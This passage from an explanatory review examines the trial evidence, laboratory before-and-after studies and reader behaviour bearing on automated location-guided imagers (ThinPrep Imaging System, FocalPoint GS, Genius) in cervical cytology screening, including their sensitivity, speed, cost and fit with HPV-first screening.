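A later and much larger study, *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, supports the idea that software can identify normal slides. In this Chinese cohort of 0.7 million women, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the slides that the software had classed as normal. Agreement with a cytologist's reading is weaker evidence than a biopsy. The study also reports higher sensitivity for CIN2+ with the software than with manual reading, but it did not randomise women and used a newer kind of system, so it doesn't test location guidance as MAVARIC did.

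### Speed, cost and the recommendation

Guided reading was much faster than manual reading. In a timing study near the end of the trial, the first reading of a slide took 1.3 minutes on the ThinPrep imager and 1.6 minutes on the FocalPoint GS, compared with about 5.4 minutes by hand. The ThinPrep time is no more than 3.5 seconds for each of the 22 fields, while a manual reader has about 2.7 seconds for each of 120. Guided readers therefore saved time by looking at fewer fields, and used little of that time to look longer at each one.

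The gain over a working day was smaller, because cytotechnologists also do rapid reviews, file records and take breaks. Kitchener and colleagues estimate that one could read 60% to 80% more slides a day with guidance. That would raise one person's yearly workload from about 8,500 slides to more than 14,000. A laboratory with 80,000 slides a year would need six screeners instead of eight or nine.

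Guided reading saved labour, but after the cost of the machines, finding each case of CIN2+ cost about the same with guided reading (£2,892) as by hand (£2,838). On these figures, manual reading was worth its extra cost if the health service was willing to pay about £5,000 for each additional case found.

Kitchener and colleagues recommended against adopting guided reading because of its lost sensitivity and marginal economics. They added that screeners found the work more monotonous. They said they would reconsider given conclusive evidence that the sensitivity problem had been resolved and the economics had improved. They were more positive about "No Further Review", which they thought could save staff time even if laboratories kept a rapid check of the cleared slides.

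### Studies in which the slide changed too

The best-known evidence on the other side is a 2007 Sydney study by Davey and colleagues. It used 55,164 split samples, in which each woman's scrape supplied both a conventional smear, read by hand, and a ThinPrep slide, read with the imager. According to the summary in Kitchener and colleagues, the ThinPrep slides with the imager led to 1.29 more cases of biopsy-confirmed high-grade disease per 1,000 women, or about 71 more women across the study. The laboratory also reported 8.6 more low-grade results per 1,000 and fewer inadequate slides (1.8% against 3.1%).

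This is a real gain for a health service choosing between the two packages. But the arms differ in both preparation and reading. One has a thick smear and a whole-slide reading, and the other has a thin, clean layer and a guided reading. The 1.29 could come from the preparation alone, from the imager alone, or from a large benefit of one that outweighed a small loss from the other. Halford and colleagues ran a study of the same form on 87,284 split samples, and its result is ambiguous in the same way.

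Roberts and colleagues avoided the problem with a third arm. They took 11,416 split samples, had the conventional smears read by hand and had the ThinPrep slides read both by hand and with the imager, then checked the results against biopsies. Kitchener and colleagues give the number of false negatives in each arm:

| Slide and reading | False negatives |
|---|---|
| Conventional smear, by hand | 28 |
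| ThinPrep, by hand | 9 |
| ThinPrep, with the imager | 14 |

The middle row shows that the new slide accounts for the whole reduction in misses and that the imager, if it had any effect, led to five more missed cases. Comparing only the first and last rows would make it look as if the imager had halved the misses. A difference of five cases is too small to distinguish from chance, but it is in the same direction as the result in MAVARIC. Sensitivity for high-grade disease was 86.8% for ThinPrep slides read by hand and 81.1% for those read with the imager.

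Other studies also suggest that preparation alone can change detection. The Dutch study *Comparing SurePath, ThinPrep, and conventional cytology as primary test method* links SurePath slides to higher detection of CIN2+ than conventional smears, but the women differed between methods, and HPV testing may account for part of the gap. In Manchester, where practices sent both types of sample from much the same population, SurePath also yielded more CIN2+ than ThinPrep (1.64% of slides against 1.40%). Two older randomised studies compared automation-assisted screening with conventional cytology. According to *Alternative technologies in cervical cancer screening*, the first found almost twice as much CIN3 and cancer with automation, and the later one found no difference.

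Kitchener and colleagues list RHINE-SAAR, a German randomised trial in Rhineland-Palatinate and Saarland, among the trials then under way, with a sample of 20,000. The control is ThinPrep slides read by hand, and the intervention is the ThinPrep imager. On that description, both arms use the same preparation, so a difference in results would come from how the slides were read. The Sydney study can't isolate the effect of reading in this way.

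Its size is a limitation, though. At Manchester's detection rate, 20,000 women would have about 300 cases of CIN2+. If each woman's slide had only one kind of reading, each arm would have roughly 150 cases. An 8% loss would then mean about 12 fewer lesions in one arm, and chance would often produce a gap that large. If people read every slide both ways, as in MAVARIC's paired arm, the same 300 lesions would probably be enough to show the loss, because the comparison depends only on the few slides where the two readings disagree.

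### Objections to the Manchester result

The guided readers may have had too little practice. The manufacturers trained eight cytotechnologists, and five were doing the guided reading near the end. This averages about 6,000 to 10,000 slides per person over three years, divided between two systems, and only about 2,500 slides went through the paired arm in the first ten months. However, Kitchener and colleagues found that disagreements between the methods were spread evenly over the trial, which a learning curve would not produce.

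However, practice without feedback may not teach readers much. One reader suggested that seeing mismatches with manual reading as they arose would help, but the protocol did not allow this because it would have broken the masking. A laboratory that adopted the system could show its readers what they had missed. Since most of the misses were plainly visible, this might recover some of the loss, but MAVARIC did not measure how much.

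The guided readers also knew that someone would read each slide in full after them, while the manual readers did not have this assurance. Knowing that a mistake would probably do no harm may have made the guided readers less careful. That would have made guided reading perform worse in the trial than in ordinary use, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

A more technical objection is that slides flagged only by the guided reading had to pass an extra review. When the manual reading was abnormal, checkers and pathologists settled its final result before anyone considered the guided result. When only the guided reading was abnormal, staff reviewed the slide again, and that later verdict became the guided result. After rapid review, guided reading alone had flagged 1,075 slides and manual reading alone had flagged 1,973. After all the checks, 294 (27%) of the guided-only slides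 and 931 (47%) of the manual-only slides remained.

It is possible to put an upper limit on the harm this could have done. If guided-only alarms had been upheld at the manual rate of 47%, and the additional ones had turned out to be CIN2+ as often as the 294 did, guided reading would have caught about 22 more lesions, and its relative sensitivity would have been 0.95 instead of 0.92. The true effect is probably smaller. Of the 62 slides with a negative final result that the laboratory happened to test for HPV, only seven were positive, about the rate for normal smears.

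The strongest objection is that a single laboratory can't represent all laboratories. The Scottish government commissioned a comparison, in six laboratories, of 40,000 ThinPrep slides read by hand with 40,000 read with the imager. In the first two phases, the imager performed as well as manual screening, according to Kitchener and colleagues. This may be because the laboratories had a different standard of manual reading, or because the comparison used a measure other than biopsy-confirmed disease.

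### Why the approval trials point the other way

Part of the answer is that the approval trials measured agreement with a panel of pathologists. Cytyc's main gain was 38 slides that the panel called ASC-US, and few women with such slides have disease that needs treatment. In Manchester, 5.2% of women with borderline smears had CIN2+, as did 12.4% of those with mild results and about 75% of those with moderate or worse results. Applying these rates to the slides that each method passed as negative in Cytyc's trial converts the imager's advantage of 44 slides into five or six lesions out of roughly 146, a gain of about 4%. Four HSIL slides account for more than half of that gain.

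So measuring against tissue greatly shrinks the imager's gain, but it can't turn a 4% gain into an 8% loss. The two trials' smear results also differ. In Cytyc's trial, guided readers reported ASC-US more often than manual readers did on smears the panel judged to be ASC-US. In Manchester, guided readers reported fewer borderline and mild changes than manual readers did.

MAVARIC also excluded the effect of better grading, which accounted for much of the imagers' advantage for HSIL+ in the approval trials. When both readings flagged a slide, the team assigned the manual grade to the guided arm as well, so the methods could differ only on slides that one flagged and the other did not. MAVARIC therefore could not detect a real improvement in grading, but it is the cleaner test of narrowing the view, because the choice of fields has little effect on grading.

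The strength of the manual reading probably matters most. In BD's trial, manual reading caught 65.7% of HSIL+ slides and guided reading caught 85.3%, according to Kitchener and colleagues, so the published 19.6% gain was in percentage points. The low manual result left a lot of room for improvement. Manchester's screeners worked under guidelines that limited them to five hours at the microscope a day, read about nine slides an hour and had a colleague rapidly recheck every negative slide. Their manual reading caught 95.5% of the lesions that either method found. The recheck also helped the guided arm, where it picked up more missed abnormal slides than in the manual arm (232 against 176), so the gap might have been wider without it.

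Inexperience with the imager is a weaker explanation, because the readers in Cytyc's trial were presumably new to it too. A difference in manual standards also fits what happened within Cytyc's trial, where only the laboratory with the best manual result lost sensitivity with the imager. Manchester's loss of 6.3 points, though measured against biopsies, falls within the range of -7 to +20 points estimated earlier from Cytyc's four laboratories.

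## What laboratories found when they switched

Most laboratories that bought an imager compared their last months of manual screening with their first months on the machine instead of running a trial, and several published the results. These comparisons cover far more slides than the approval trials, and ordinary staff read the slides as part of their routine work. But the two periods contain different slides from different women, so any other change between them can look like an effect of the imager.

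### A year before and a year after

Magee-Womens Hospital in Pittsburgh switched to the ThinPrep Imaging System in December 2004. *Introduction of the Thin Prep Imaging System™ (TIS)* (Chivukula et al., 2007) compared the year after the switch with the year before. The same cytotechnologists read the slides in both years, and the women came from the same practice.

| Laboratory's report | By hand (95,899 slides) | With the imager (104,457 slides) |
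|---|---|---|
| ASC-US | 8.79% | 8.70% |
| LSIL | 3.90% | 4.22% |
| ASC-H | 0.50% | 0.61% |
| HSIL+ | 0.60% | 0.68% |
| Atypical glandular cells | 0.30% | 0.28% |
| Unsatisfactory | 1.80% | 1.13% |

HSIL+ reports rose by a statistically significant 14% (p = 0.022), and Chivukula and colleagues conclude that the imager made HSIL detection more accurate. But among women with an ASC-H or HSIL+ report, doctors diagnosed 277 cases of CIN2+ by biopsy in the manual year and 320 in the imager year, or 289 and 306 per 100,000 slides. This 6% rise could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.90 to 1.25). Biopsies showing only CIN1, the grade below CIN2, rose from 295 to 427, or by a third per slide, so most of the extra high-grade reports led to a low-grade biopsy. In both years, about 30% of the women with these reports had no biopsy on record.

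Other American laboratories saw larger changes. Papillo and colleagues worked at an academic centre that had been reporting HSIL+ on only 0.25% of slides. According to their paper, *Effectiveness of the ThinPrep Imaging System* (2008), reports of ASC-US rose by 34% in the year after the switch, ASC-H by 48%, LSIL by 29% and HSIL by 24%. Lozano found 38% more HSIL. In *Implementation of the ThinPrep Imaging System in a tertiary military medical center*, Duby and colleagues also found a significant rise in HSIL after their hospital switched.

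Pacheco, Conley and colleagues (2008), in *Concordance between original screening and final diagnosis using imager vs. manual screen*, compared the first six months of 2004 (79,791 cases, read by hand) with the first six months of 2005 (76,887 cases, read with the imager). The laboratory detected significantly more high-grade lesions in the second period, and each cytotechnologist read an average of 2.2 more slides an hour. Agreement between cytotechnologists and pathologists was nearly unchanged, with a weighted kappa of 0.74 before and 0.73 after. If only the cytotechnologists had become more willing to call cells abnormal, the pathologists would presumably have overruled them more often, but the steady agreement doesn't rule out the same change in both groups.

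### Other reasons for a rise

A laboratory can report more abnormal slides because it has lowered its threshold for calling a cell abnormal. Thresholds vary widely between laboratories. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* cites an American study in which four laboratories serving similar populations called between 3.8% and 9.9% of slides abnormal. That gap is larger than any change in the before-and-after studies.

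HPV tests help to show whether a laboratory's threshold has changed, because their results don't depend on how the reader judges the cells. If a laboratory starts to call harmless slides ASC-US, its ASC-US rate rises and the share of women with that result who carry HPV falls. Thrall, Russell and colleagues (2008), in *Use of the ThinPrep® Imaging System*, point out that this happened in two laboratories. ASC-US reports rose from 4.09% to 6.52% of slides in Lozano's laboratory and from 3.1% to 4.0% in that of Dziura and colleagues, while the HPV-positive share fell in both. Miller and colleagues found the reverse, with ASC-US falling from 5.59% to 4.72% and the HPV-positive share rising. All three laboratories had bought the same machine, which seems unlikely to have pushed ASC-US rates in opposite directions, so Thrall and colleagues think the thresholds changed.

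The results of Papillo and colleagues are harder to dismiss. The HPV-positive share fell for ASC-US, which suggests a looser threshold there. For ASC-H and LSIL, the HPV-positive share and the share confirmed by biopsy both stayed level, and for HSIL the confirmed share rose. A looser threshold would have lowered these figures. However, a year in which more of the women had disease would produce the same pattern, and a comparison of two years cannot rule that out.

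Practice with the machine is another possible cause. Lozano saw a sudden change in ASC-US reports during the first months, which Thrall and colleagues describe as a learning curve, but the rate was still above the previous year's in the last month of the study. Pittsburgh's figures are also harder to interpret because the laboratory adopted the new stain six months before it installed the imager, and so used the stain for half of its "manual" year.

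### Both methods in the same year

The University of Rochester Medical Center in New York avoided most of these problems by accident. It ran all its ThinPrep slides through the imager from September 2005 but did not have enough Review Scopes, so cytotechnologists kept reading about two thirds of the slides by hand. Two papers compare the methods over the same twelve months, July 2006 to June 2007. Thrall and colleagues cover ASC-US, and *Effect of Thin Prep® imaging system on laboratory rate and relative sensitivity* (2013) covers ASC-H and HSIL, with follow-up to 2010. The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

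| | With the imager | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| ASC-US | 977 of 23,103 (4.23%) | 1,924 of 45,789 (4.20%) |
| HPV-positive share of ASC-US | 47.4% | 50.2% |
| ASC-H | 62 of 23,111 (0.27%) | 153 of 47,380 (0.32%) |
| HSIL | 71 of 23,111 (0.31%) | 164 of 47,380 (0.35%) |
| CIN2 or CIN3 found after an ASC-H report | 18 | 50 |
| CIN2 or CIN3 found after an HSIL report | 45 | 95 |

Rochester did not see the rise in high-grade reports that the other laboratories saw. If anything, these reports were slightly less common with the imager, though none of the differences in reporting rates is significant. The 2013 paper puts the relative sensitivity of guided reading at 0.74 for ASC-H and 0.97 for HSIL, and concludes that either method is acceptable. But it makes more sense to combine the two categories, since both send a woman to colposcopy. The imager group then has 63 cases and the other group 145,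 which gives a relative sensitivity of 0.89 with an interval from 0.66 to 1.20. Adding the cases that doctors found after ASC-US reports (26 and 50) raises the estimate to 0.93. The randomised Manchester trial found 0.92. Rochester had too few cases to confirm a loss of that size, but its results are at least as consistent with that loss as with no loss.

This comparison also has weaknesses. The cytotechnologists chose which slides to read on the imager. The 2013 paper describes their choice as random, but three people who preferred the machine did 75% of the guided reading, so the study partly compares those three with their colleagues. Rochester's pathologists also aimed to keep about half of their ASC-US cases HPV-positive. Such a target tends to keep a laboratory's ASC-US rate steady whichever method it uses, and Thrall and colleagues acknowledge that this probably contributed to their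 result.

### Women reported as negative

Neither design provides much information about the slides that the laboratory passed, which matter most for location guidance. As in Manchester, few of the women with these slides had a biopsy, so the Rochester researchers could calculate only relative sensitivity.

The 17 cytotechnologists at the Pittsburgh laboratory each reread by hand 200 slides that the laboratory had called negative with the imager, 3,400 in all. They found four missed abnormalities, all LSIL. Chivukula and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 0.012%, but 4 out of 3,400 is 0.12%, ten times as high.

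They also write that the imager "did not miss any detectible high-grade lesions". Finding no missed lesions in 3,400 slides is compatible with up to about 0.09% of slides containing one. At that rate, the laboratory could have missed high-grade lesions in up to 78 of the roughly 88,000 slides it passed as negative that year. It reported 714 slides as HSIL+.

The reread may not have been very thorough either. In Cytyc's trial, three of the 428 sampled double negatives were ASC-US. At that rate the Pittsburgh sample would have included about 24, yet the study lists none. The count may have covered only LSIL and worse, or the cytotechnologists, who knew that every slide had already passed, may not have looked very carefully.

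### The same slides a year later

There are fewer such studies of FocalPoint GS. Stein, Fregnani and colleagues (2013), in *Performance and Reproducibility of Gynecologic Cytology Interpretation Using the FocalPoint System*, mention a Connecticut laboratory that reported more ASC-US and LSIL after adopting the system than in the 16 months before. They also mention an Ontario study of 10,233 cases, which found no difference for the combined category of LSIL or worse, but more false negatives for LSIL and ASC-US with the machine.

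In their own project, RODEO, Stein and colleagues kept the population constant by having the same slides read twice. Cytotechnologists at Barretos Cancer Hospital in Brazil read SurePath slides manually during routine work between May 2010 and August 2011. About 12 months later, the same group reread them with FocalPoint GS. BD Brazil supplied collection kits and equipment, and hospital staff designed the study, screened the slides and did the statistics.

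The fullest breakdown is a table of 9,345 slides in *Cervicovaginal cytology in patients undergoing pelvic radiotherapy using the Focalpoint system*, by Stein, Fregnani and colleagues (2015). The table does not separate out the 378 slides from women who had had pelvic radiotherapy, which can distort normal cells for years.

| Report | By hand | With FocalPoint GS |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 8,916 (95.4%) | 8,840 (94.6%) |
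| ASC-US | 78 (0.8%) | 102 (1.1%) |
| ASC-H or atypical glandular cells | 100 (1.1%) | 127 (1.4%) |
| LSIL | 118 (1.3%) | 157 (1.7%) |
| HSIL or worse | 133 (1.4%) | 119 (1.3%) |

Guided reading produced more abnormal reports (505 versus 429) but fewer reports of HSIL or worse. BD's approval trial, by contrast, showed a large gain for HSIL or worse but none overall.

Biopsies found CIN2+ in 147 women whose slides the manual reading had called abnormal and in 146 women whose slides the guided reading had called abnormal. This comparison probably understates how well guided reading did. The guided readings came a year later, and doctors must have ordered most biopsies because of the manual report, so a lesion that only the guided reader noticed had little chance of being biopsied. The guided readers also lacked the clinical information that the manual readers had, which helps with doubtful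 cells.

The 2013 paper uses a stricter test, counting CIN2+ on biopsy as detected only if the reader called the slide HSIL or worse. Before a pathologist's review, sensitivity was 52.8% by hand and 45.3% with the machine. After review, sensitivity was 59.6% by hand and 60.4% with the machine, and specificity was 83.0% and 76.0%. As in the approval trials, these figures depend in large part on how readers graded the slides. Stein and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods, but a study of 337 biopsied women could miss a moderate one.

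RODEO also shows the importance of manually reviewing slides that the software cannot handle. FocalPoint put 101 of 120 HSIL slides in its most suspicious fifth and none in its least suspicious. But for seven HSIL slides and two of the three cancers, it produced no usable fields or flagged the slide for manual review. Stein and colleagues explain that such slides usually held so many bizarre cells that the software could not classify them. Full manual review caught these cases, and a laboratory that skipped it would have missed both cancers. The ranking may look better than it is, because the diagnoses in this table come from the guided readers, so a lesion they missed on a low-ranked slide would count as negative.

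### Accuracy and speed in a recent study

Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, compared the ThinPrep Imaging System with Hologic's digital Genius system at ProPath, a large commercial laboratory in Dallas. They used 1,500 consecutive slides from one week. Two pairs of readers, each with a cytotechnologist and a pathologist, took part. Each pair read 750 slides on both systems, two weeks apart. One pair started with the ThinPrep system and the other with Genius.

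Hologic funded the study, according to the study's MEDLINE record, and employs two of the eight authors. The company makes both products but has a commercial reason to want the new one to look better.

On the ThinPrep Imaging System, the pairs called 66 of 87 abnormal slides abnormal (75.9%, interval about 66% to 84%) and 1,348 of 1,402 negative slides negative (96.1%). With the digital system, the corresponding figures were 85.1% and 92.0%. Only the difference for negative slides, which favoured the older system, was significant.

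The 75.9% mostly measures how often a second pair of people repeated the first result, not sensitivity, because Murphy and colleagues took the laboratory's original report as the truth, and the laboratory's usual method was the same imager. Of the 87 abnormal slides, 56 were ASC-US, a grade on which readers disagree under any method, and only four were HSIL. Murphy and colleagues do not report the grades of the 21 lost slides. They had no biopsies, and they excluded slides that either machine could not image.

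The timing is probably more useful. On the older system, a cytotechnologist averaged 133 seconds per slide, and the whole case took 138 seconds including the pathologist's time. On the digital system, a case took 70 seconds. In Manchester, the first reading on the ThinPrep imager took only 78 seconds. The Dallas times ran from the opening of a case to the entry of a diagnosis, so they included interruptions, and Murphy and colleagues excluded only readings of about 13 minutes or more. Still, 133 seconds is close to the 144 available per slide at the American limit of 200 slides in eight hours.

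### Use in late 2026

Location-guided microscopy is still an established way of reading Pap slides in the United States, but digital systems are starting to replace it. Murphy and colleagues call image-guided testing the current American gold standard and treat the ThinPrep Imaging System as the standard of care. Exact numbers of laboratories are hard to find.

The digital systems still direct the reader to cells that software has selected. *Technical considerations during validation of Genius digital diagnostic system* (CAP Today, April 2026) describes pathology laboratories as moving to such systems and reports scanning faults that one group found while testing Genius on 909 archived slides. Elishaev and Zhao, in *Assessment of the efficacy and accuracy of cervical cytology screening*, tried the same system on 890 slides because they intended to use it routinely. Hologic also features its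 customers in its advertising, including a laboratory called Arbor in *One Lab's Commitment to Women's Health Helps Set a New Standard*.

The Institute of Biomedical Science, a British professional body, promotes digital cytology in a paper summarised in IBMS (2024). According to the summary, the technology is in routine use across Europe, Australia and New Zealand, but Britain has been slow to adopt it. British laboratories may never have widely adopted the intermediate step between manual screening and digital cytology. A presentation at a British cytology meeting (BAC, 2024) proposed a study comparing Genius with manual screening, which suggests that reading whole slides by hand was still the normal method in Britain.

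### When only HPV-positive women have cytology

All the studies above come from laboratories that read slides from a broad mix of women. Several countries now test for HPV first and examine the cells only if the virus is present. England's programme checks samples for high-risk HPV, and women who have missed screening can take that test at home (NHS England, *NHS rolls out discreet home-testing kits against cervical cancer*, 2026). If it is positive, a nurse or doctor takes a sample to check for changed cells.

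This changes which slides the imager receives. The table covers 10,000 women under each policy. It uses the Manchester figures of 5.5% for abnormal slides and 15% for HPV among women with normal smears. The other inputs are assumptions: two thirds of abnormal slides come from HPV-positive women, and guided readers trigger full review of 95% of abnormal slides and 10% of normal ones.

| | Cytology for everyone | Cytology for HPV-positive women only |
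|---|---|---|
| Slides to read | 10,000 | 1,785 |
| Abnormal slides | 550 (5.5%) | 367 (20.6%) |
| Slides that go to full review | 1,468 (15%) | 491 (28%) |
| Slides passed on selected fields alone | 8,532 | 1,294 |
| Abnormal slides among those passed | 28 | 18 |

When only HPV-positive women have cytology, the share of slides that get a full review nearly doubles, and the number passed on their selected fields alone falls by about 85%. But about one in 70 passed slides is abnormal, compared with about one in 300 when everyone has cytology. Missing abnormal cells outside the selected fields also matters more, because a woman with abnormal cells is more likely to have precancer if she also has HPV. However, NHS England invites women with HPV back sooner than the usual five years, so a missed lesion has less time to grow before the next screening.

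The imager also saves less time when HPV testing comes first. If the selected fields take one minute and a full review takes 5.4 minutes, the time for manual reading in Manchester, guided reading saves about two thirds of the manual time with cytology for everyone. With HPV testing first, it saves a little over half, on less than a fifth as many slides, so a laboratory has a weaker reason to buy the machine.

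These figures don't account for the possibility that cytotechnologists read differently under HPV-first screening, when they know that every woman whose slide they read carries the virus. Richardson, El-Zein and colleagues (2015), in *HPV DNA Testing With Cytology Triage in Cervical Cancer Screening*, studied this by having cytotechnicians reread slides with the HPV result revealed and comparing these readings with the original ones, made without it.

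## How cytotechnologists behave when the fields are chosen for them

Cytyc expected its imager to make cytotechnologists more attentive as well as faster. CLP Magazine interviewed two of its executives shortly before the clinical trials began in 2000. Dan Levangie, who ran commercial operations, called a cytotechnologist's life in the laboratory "mundane and tedious", because most of the slides are normal. David Zahniser, the vice president of scientific affairs, said that the mind wanders at the microscope. He thought that if cytotechnologists had only a limited number of suspicious fields to look at, "one could assume an increased level of vigilance".

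Zahniser presented this as a guess, and it is a reasonable one for abnormal slides, since the typical HSIL slide in Hologic's bench study had 20 abnormal fields among its 22. But most slides are normal, and Zahniser also said that most normal slides have some cells that look abnormal to the imager. On those slides the reader gets 22 fields of harmless look-alikes. In Manchester about 5.5% of slides were abnormal. If each had 14 abnormal fields, the median for LSIL in the bench study, only 3.5% of the fields a reader saw would be abnormal.

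Kitchener and colleagues estimate from workload surveys that a cytotechnologist reads eight or nine slides an hour by hand and 19 or 20 with guidance. At Manchester's rate of abnormality, a cytotechnologist would see an abnormal slide about every two hours by hand and about every hour with guidance. Guidance should help if alertness depends on the time since the last abnormal cell, but should make no difference if alertness depends on the proportion of slides that are abnormal, because that proportion stays the same.

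### Monotony in Manchester

Five people who used the machines in the MAVARIC trial answered a staff survey. All five strongly agreed that guided reading was more monotonous than manual reading. Four disagreed that it was easier to concentrate with the automated system, and one was neutral. Two found guided work more challenging, three did not, and none preferred it overall.

Kitchener and colleagues add that some staff thought manual reading was monotonous too, but the researchers may have misread the comments. One respondent wrote of monotony "in both systems" and another that both made the work more monotonous. The question was about discomfort with particular machines, so these respondents probably meant the ThinPrep imager and the FocalPoint GS.

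Five opinions from one laboratory are too few to show whether guided readers miss more because they are bored. Kitchener and colleagues say only that monotony "could result in lower levels of vigilance". The missed slides are better evidence, because most of them had abnormal cells in the selected fields. Halford and colleagues, whose split-sample study had a similar review, found abnormal cells in the selected fields of 31 of 37 missed slides (84%). The share in Manchester was the same, excluding slides that FocalPoint had cleared without human review.

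On most of Halford's 31 slides, abnormal cells appeared in five of the 22 fields. That is few for an abnormal slide, but a reader who recognizes abnormal cells in 60% of the fields that contain them, as assumed earlier, would miss all five only 1% of the time. A brief lapse of attention might explain one or two missed fields, but is less likely to explain five. It seems more likely that the reader saw the first of these cells, judged it harmless, and then judged similar cells the same way. In that case the problem is the reader's threshold for calling a cell abnormal, and more alertness would not have helped much.

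Four of the five survey respondents also reported motion sickness when they read a whole slide on the ThinPrep microscope, and one blamed the continuous movement of the slide. All five strongly disagreed that they preferred it to the FocalPoint GS for full manual review. A reader who expects full review to make them ill has a motive to leave a doubtful cell unmarked. There is no sign that this led to missed lesions, though, because the ThinPrep imager did no worse against manual reading than the FocalPoint GS did. Kitchener and colleagues note that the equipment has since had some redesign. In the second phase of the Scottish comparison, laboratories took abnormal slides off the imager and read them on a standard microscope.

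### Three readers on the same machine

Hologic's timing study of the Integrated Imager shows how differently cytotechnologists use the option of full review. Three cytotechnologists, who did not know the diagnoses, each received a set of 400 slides, about 10% of them abnormal. They worked three eight-hour days in each of two modes, at least a week apart. In sequential mode, the cytotechnologist scanned a slide and read it straight away. In batched mode, the machine had scanned all the slides beforehand. The last two columns of the table compare each reader's results with the panel's diagnosis, counting ASC-US or worse as abnormal.

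| Reader and mode | Slides read | Sent to full review after the 22 fields | Abnormal slides called abnormal | Negative slides called negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sequential | 255 | 42 (16%) | 100% | 97% |
| 1, batched | 365 | 51 (14%) | 97% | 96% |
| 2, sequential | 285 | 100 (35%) | 100% | 76% |
| 2, batched | 340 | 109 (32%) | 100% | 79% |
| 3, sequential | 300 | 57 (19%) | 91% | 94% |
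| 3, batched | 353 | 75 (21%) | 100% | 90% |

Hologic prints 37 full reviews for the third reader in the sequential mode, but the reader's slides then add up to 280 instead of 300. A count of 57 would bring the total to 300 and match the printed rate of 19%.

The second reader opened about twice as many slides as the first in both modes, a gap far too large to be chance. The readers probably had different personal thresholds for opening a slide. This fits Cytyc's earlier repeat readings, in which changing the cytotechnologist affected agreement more than changing the imager. The MAVARIC protocol makes the same distinction, describing location guidance as a way to standardise the scanning of slides, "if not the actual interpretation". However, the readers had different sets, so the second may have received more awkward negatives. The agreement between the modes doesn't rule this out if each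 reader kept the same set for both, as the interval between them suggests.

The machine therefore selects the 22 fields that every reader sees, and the reader's threshold determines how often the remaining fields are viewed. If each slide has 120 fields, then in the sequential mode the first reader looked at about 32% of all fields, the second at about 49% and the third at about 35%.

Hologic does not report how many of the opened slides were negative, but the other figures allow an estimate. Suppose that exactly 10% of each reader's slides were abnormal and that the reader opened every slide that he or she went on to call abnormal correctly. In the sequential mode:

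| Reader | Negative slides (estimate) | Opened for full review | Called abnormal in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 17 (7%) | 7 |
| 2 | 257 | 72 (28%) | 62 |
| 3 | 270 | 30 (11%) | 16 |

In the sequential mode, the second reader opened about 72 negative slides and still called about 62 of them abnormal after full review. In the batched mode, the figures were about 75 and 64. Full review rarely overturned this reader's first suspicion, presumably because the reader applied the same threshold at both stages. The other two readers cleared roughly half of the negative slides they opened in the sequential mode but far fewer in the batched mode, and their numbers are too small to interpret.

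A reader with a low threshold marks more harmless cells and so also opens more of the slides with a location miss, a benefit that the accuracy figures don't measure. On these estimates, the first reader would open about 7% of such slides and the second about 28%. If the imager failed on 50 of 1,000 abnormal slides, the first reader would open about four of them and the second about 14, but each would still have to find the lesion.

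Calling more slides abnormal to avoid missing disease would lead to many unnecessary referrals. Among 9,000 negative slides, the second reader would send about 2,160 to a pathologist as abnormal, and the first about 270. The second reader did not clearly find more disease. In the sequential mode, the first reader also called every abnormal slide abnormal, while opening fewer than half as many slides. But each reader had only 25 to 35 abnormal slides in each mode, so one missed slide changes sensitivity by three or four percentage points. The study is therefore too small to show whether a looser threshold catches more disease.

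The study also provides little evidence of how much time the extra full reviews took. In the sequential mode, the second reader screened a median of 95 slides a day, compared with the first reader's 87, despite doing more full reviews. In the batched mode, the second reader screened 110 and the first reader 123. Hologic gives laboratories weights for counting slides toward the daily limit of 100. A sequential slide passed on its fields counts as 0.85, and one that also goes to full review counts as 1.85. By these weights, the second reader's sequential workload was equivalent to about 114 slides a day.

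### When abnormal slides are rare

A reader's threshold may also depend on how often abnormal slides turn up. In laboratory experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The message matters*, a study of computer prompts in breast screening, cites many such experiments, as well as research that found the effect in expert mammographers in the clinic. It also gives an estimate that 20% to 40% of breast cancers are missed at first screening, although rarity can only be part of the reason. The closest evidence for the Pap test is from Evans and colleagues, who reported in 2011 that cytologists also miss more when abnormalities are rare.

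When abnormal cells are rare, cytotechnologists may miss them because they stop searching too soon or because they want stronger evidence before they call something abnormal. Location guidance should reduce the first problem inside the selected fields, because the reader steps through a fixed list instead of deciding when to stop. It does nothing about the second, because a cytotechnologist who has screened 200 slides without seeing a high-grade cell has the same reason to doubt the next dark nucleus whether the machine or a person found it.

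Hologic's studies of the Integrated Imager allow a rough check of the low-prevalence effect because they used very different mixes of slides. In the bench study, where more than half of the slides were abnormal, readers marked at least one field in about 22% of readings of negative slides. In the timing study, where about 10% were abnormal, the three readers together opened roughly 14% to 16% of negative slides. The lower rate in the timing study is consistent with the effect, in which readers are slower to suspect a cell when abnormal slides are less common.

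Readers in the timing study called 97% of abnormal slides abnormal in the sequential mode and 99% in the batched mode, compared with 89.8% in Hologic's clinical trial of the same machine, where half of the slides were abnormal. If rarity had made readers miss more, the timing study, where abnormal slides were rarer, should have had the lower sensitivity. But the studies used different people and slides, and in the clinical trial a pathologist also read each slide, so neither comparison is strong evidence. Abnormal slides were also not especially rare in the timing study. Hologic puts the usual share of abnormal cases in practice at 10% to 20%, and any effect of rarity would matter most for HSIL, which in Cytyc's trial was found on about one slide in a hundred or fewer.

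The change to HPV testing first should help here. In the earlier worked example, restricting cytology to HPV-positive women raised the share of abnormal slides a laboratory reads from 5.5% to about 21%. The rise may be smaller once vaccinated women are being screened. Kitchener and colleagues expected that HPV testing first would then keep the abnormal share roughly where it was at the time of the trial, or perhaps push it higher because knowing that a test was positive would bias the reader. A laboratory that still reads slides from everyone will see fewer abnormal slides as vaccinated women reach screening age. Kitchener and colleagues expected 60% to 70% less CIN2+ among these women and mention the concern that vigilance may fall. They suggest that guidance might help by drawing readers to abnormal areas. Zahniser expressed the same hope before the first trial, but MAVARIC gave it little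 support.

### Prompts and the places they leave out

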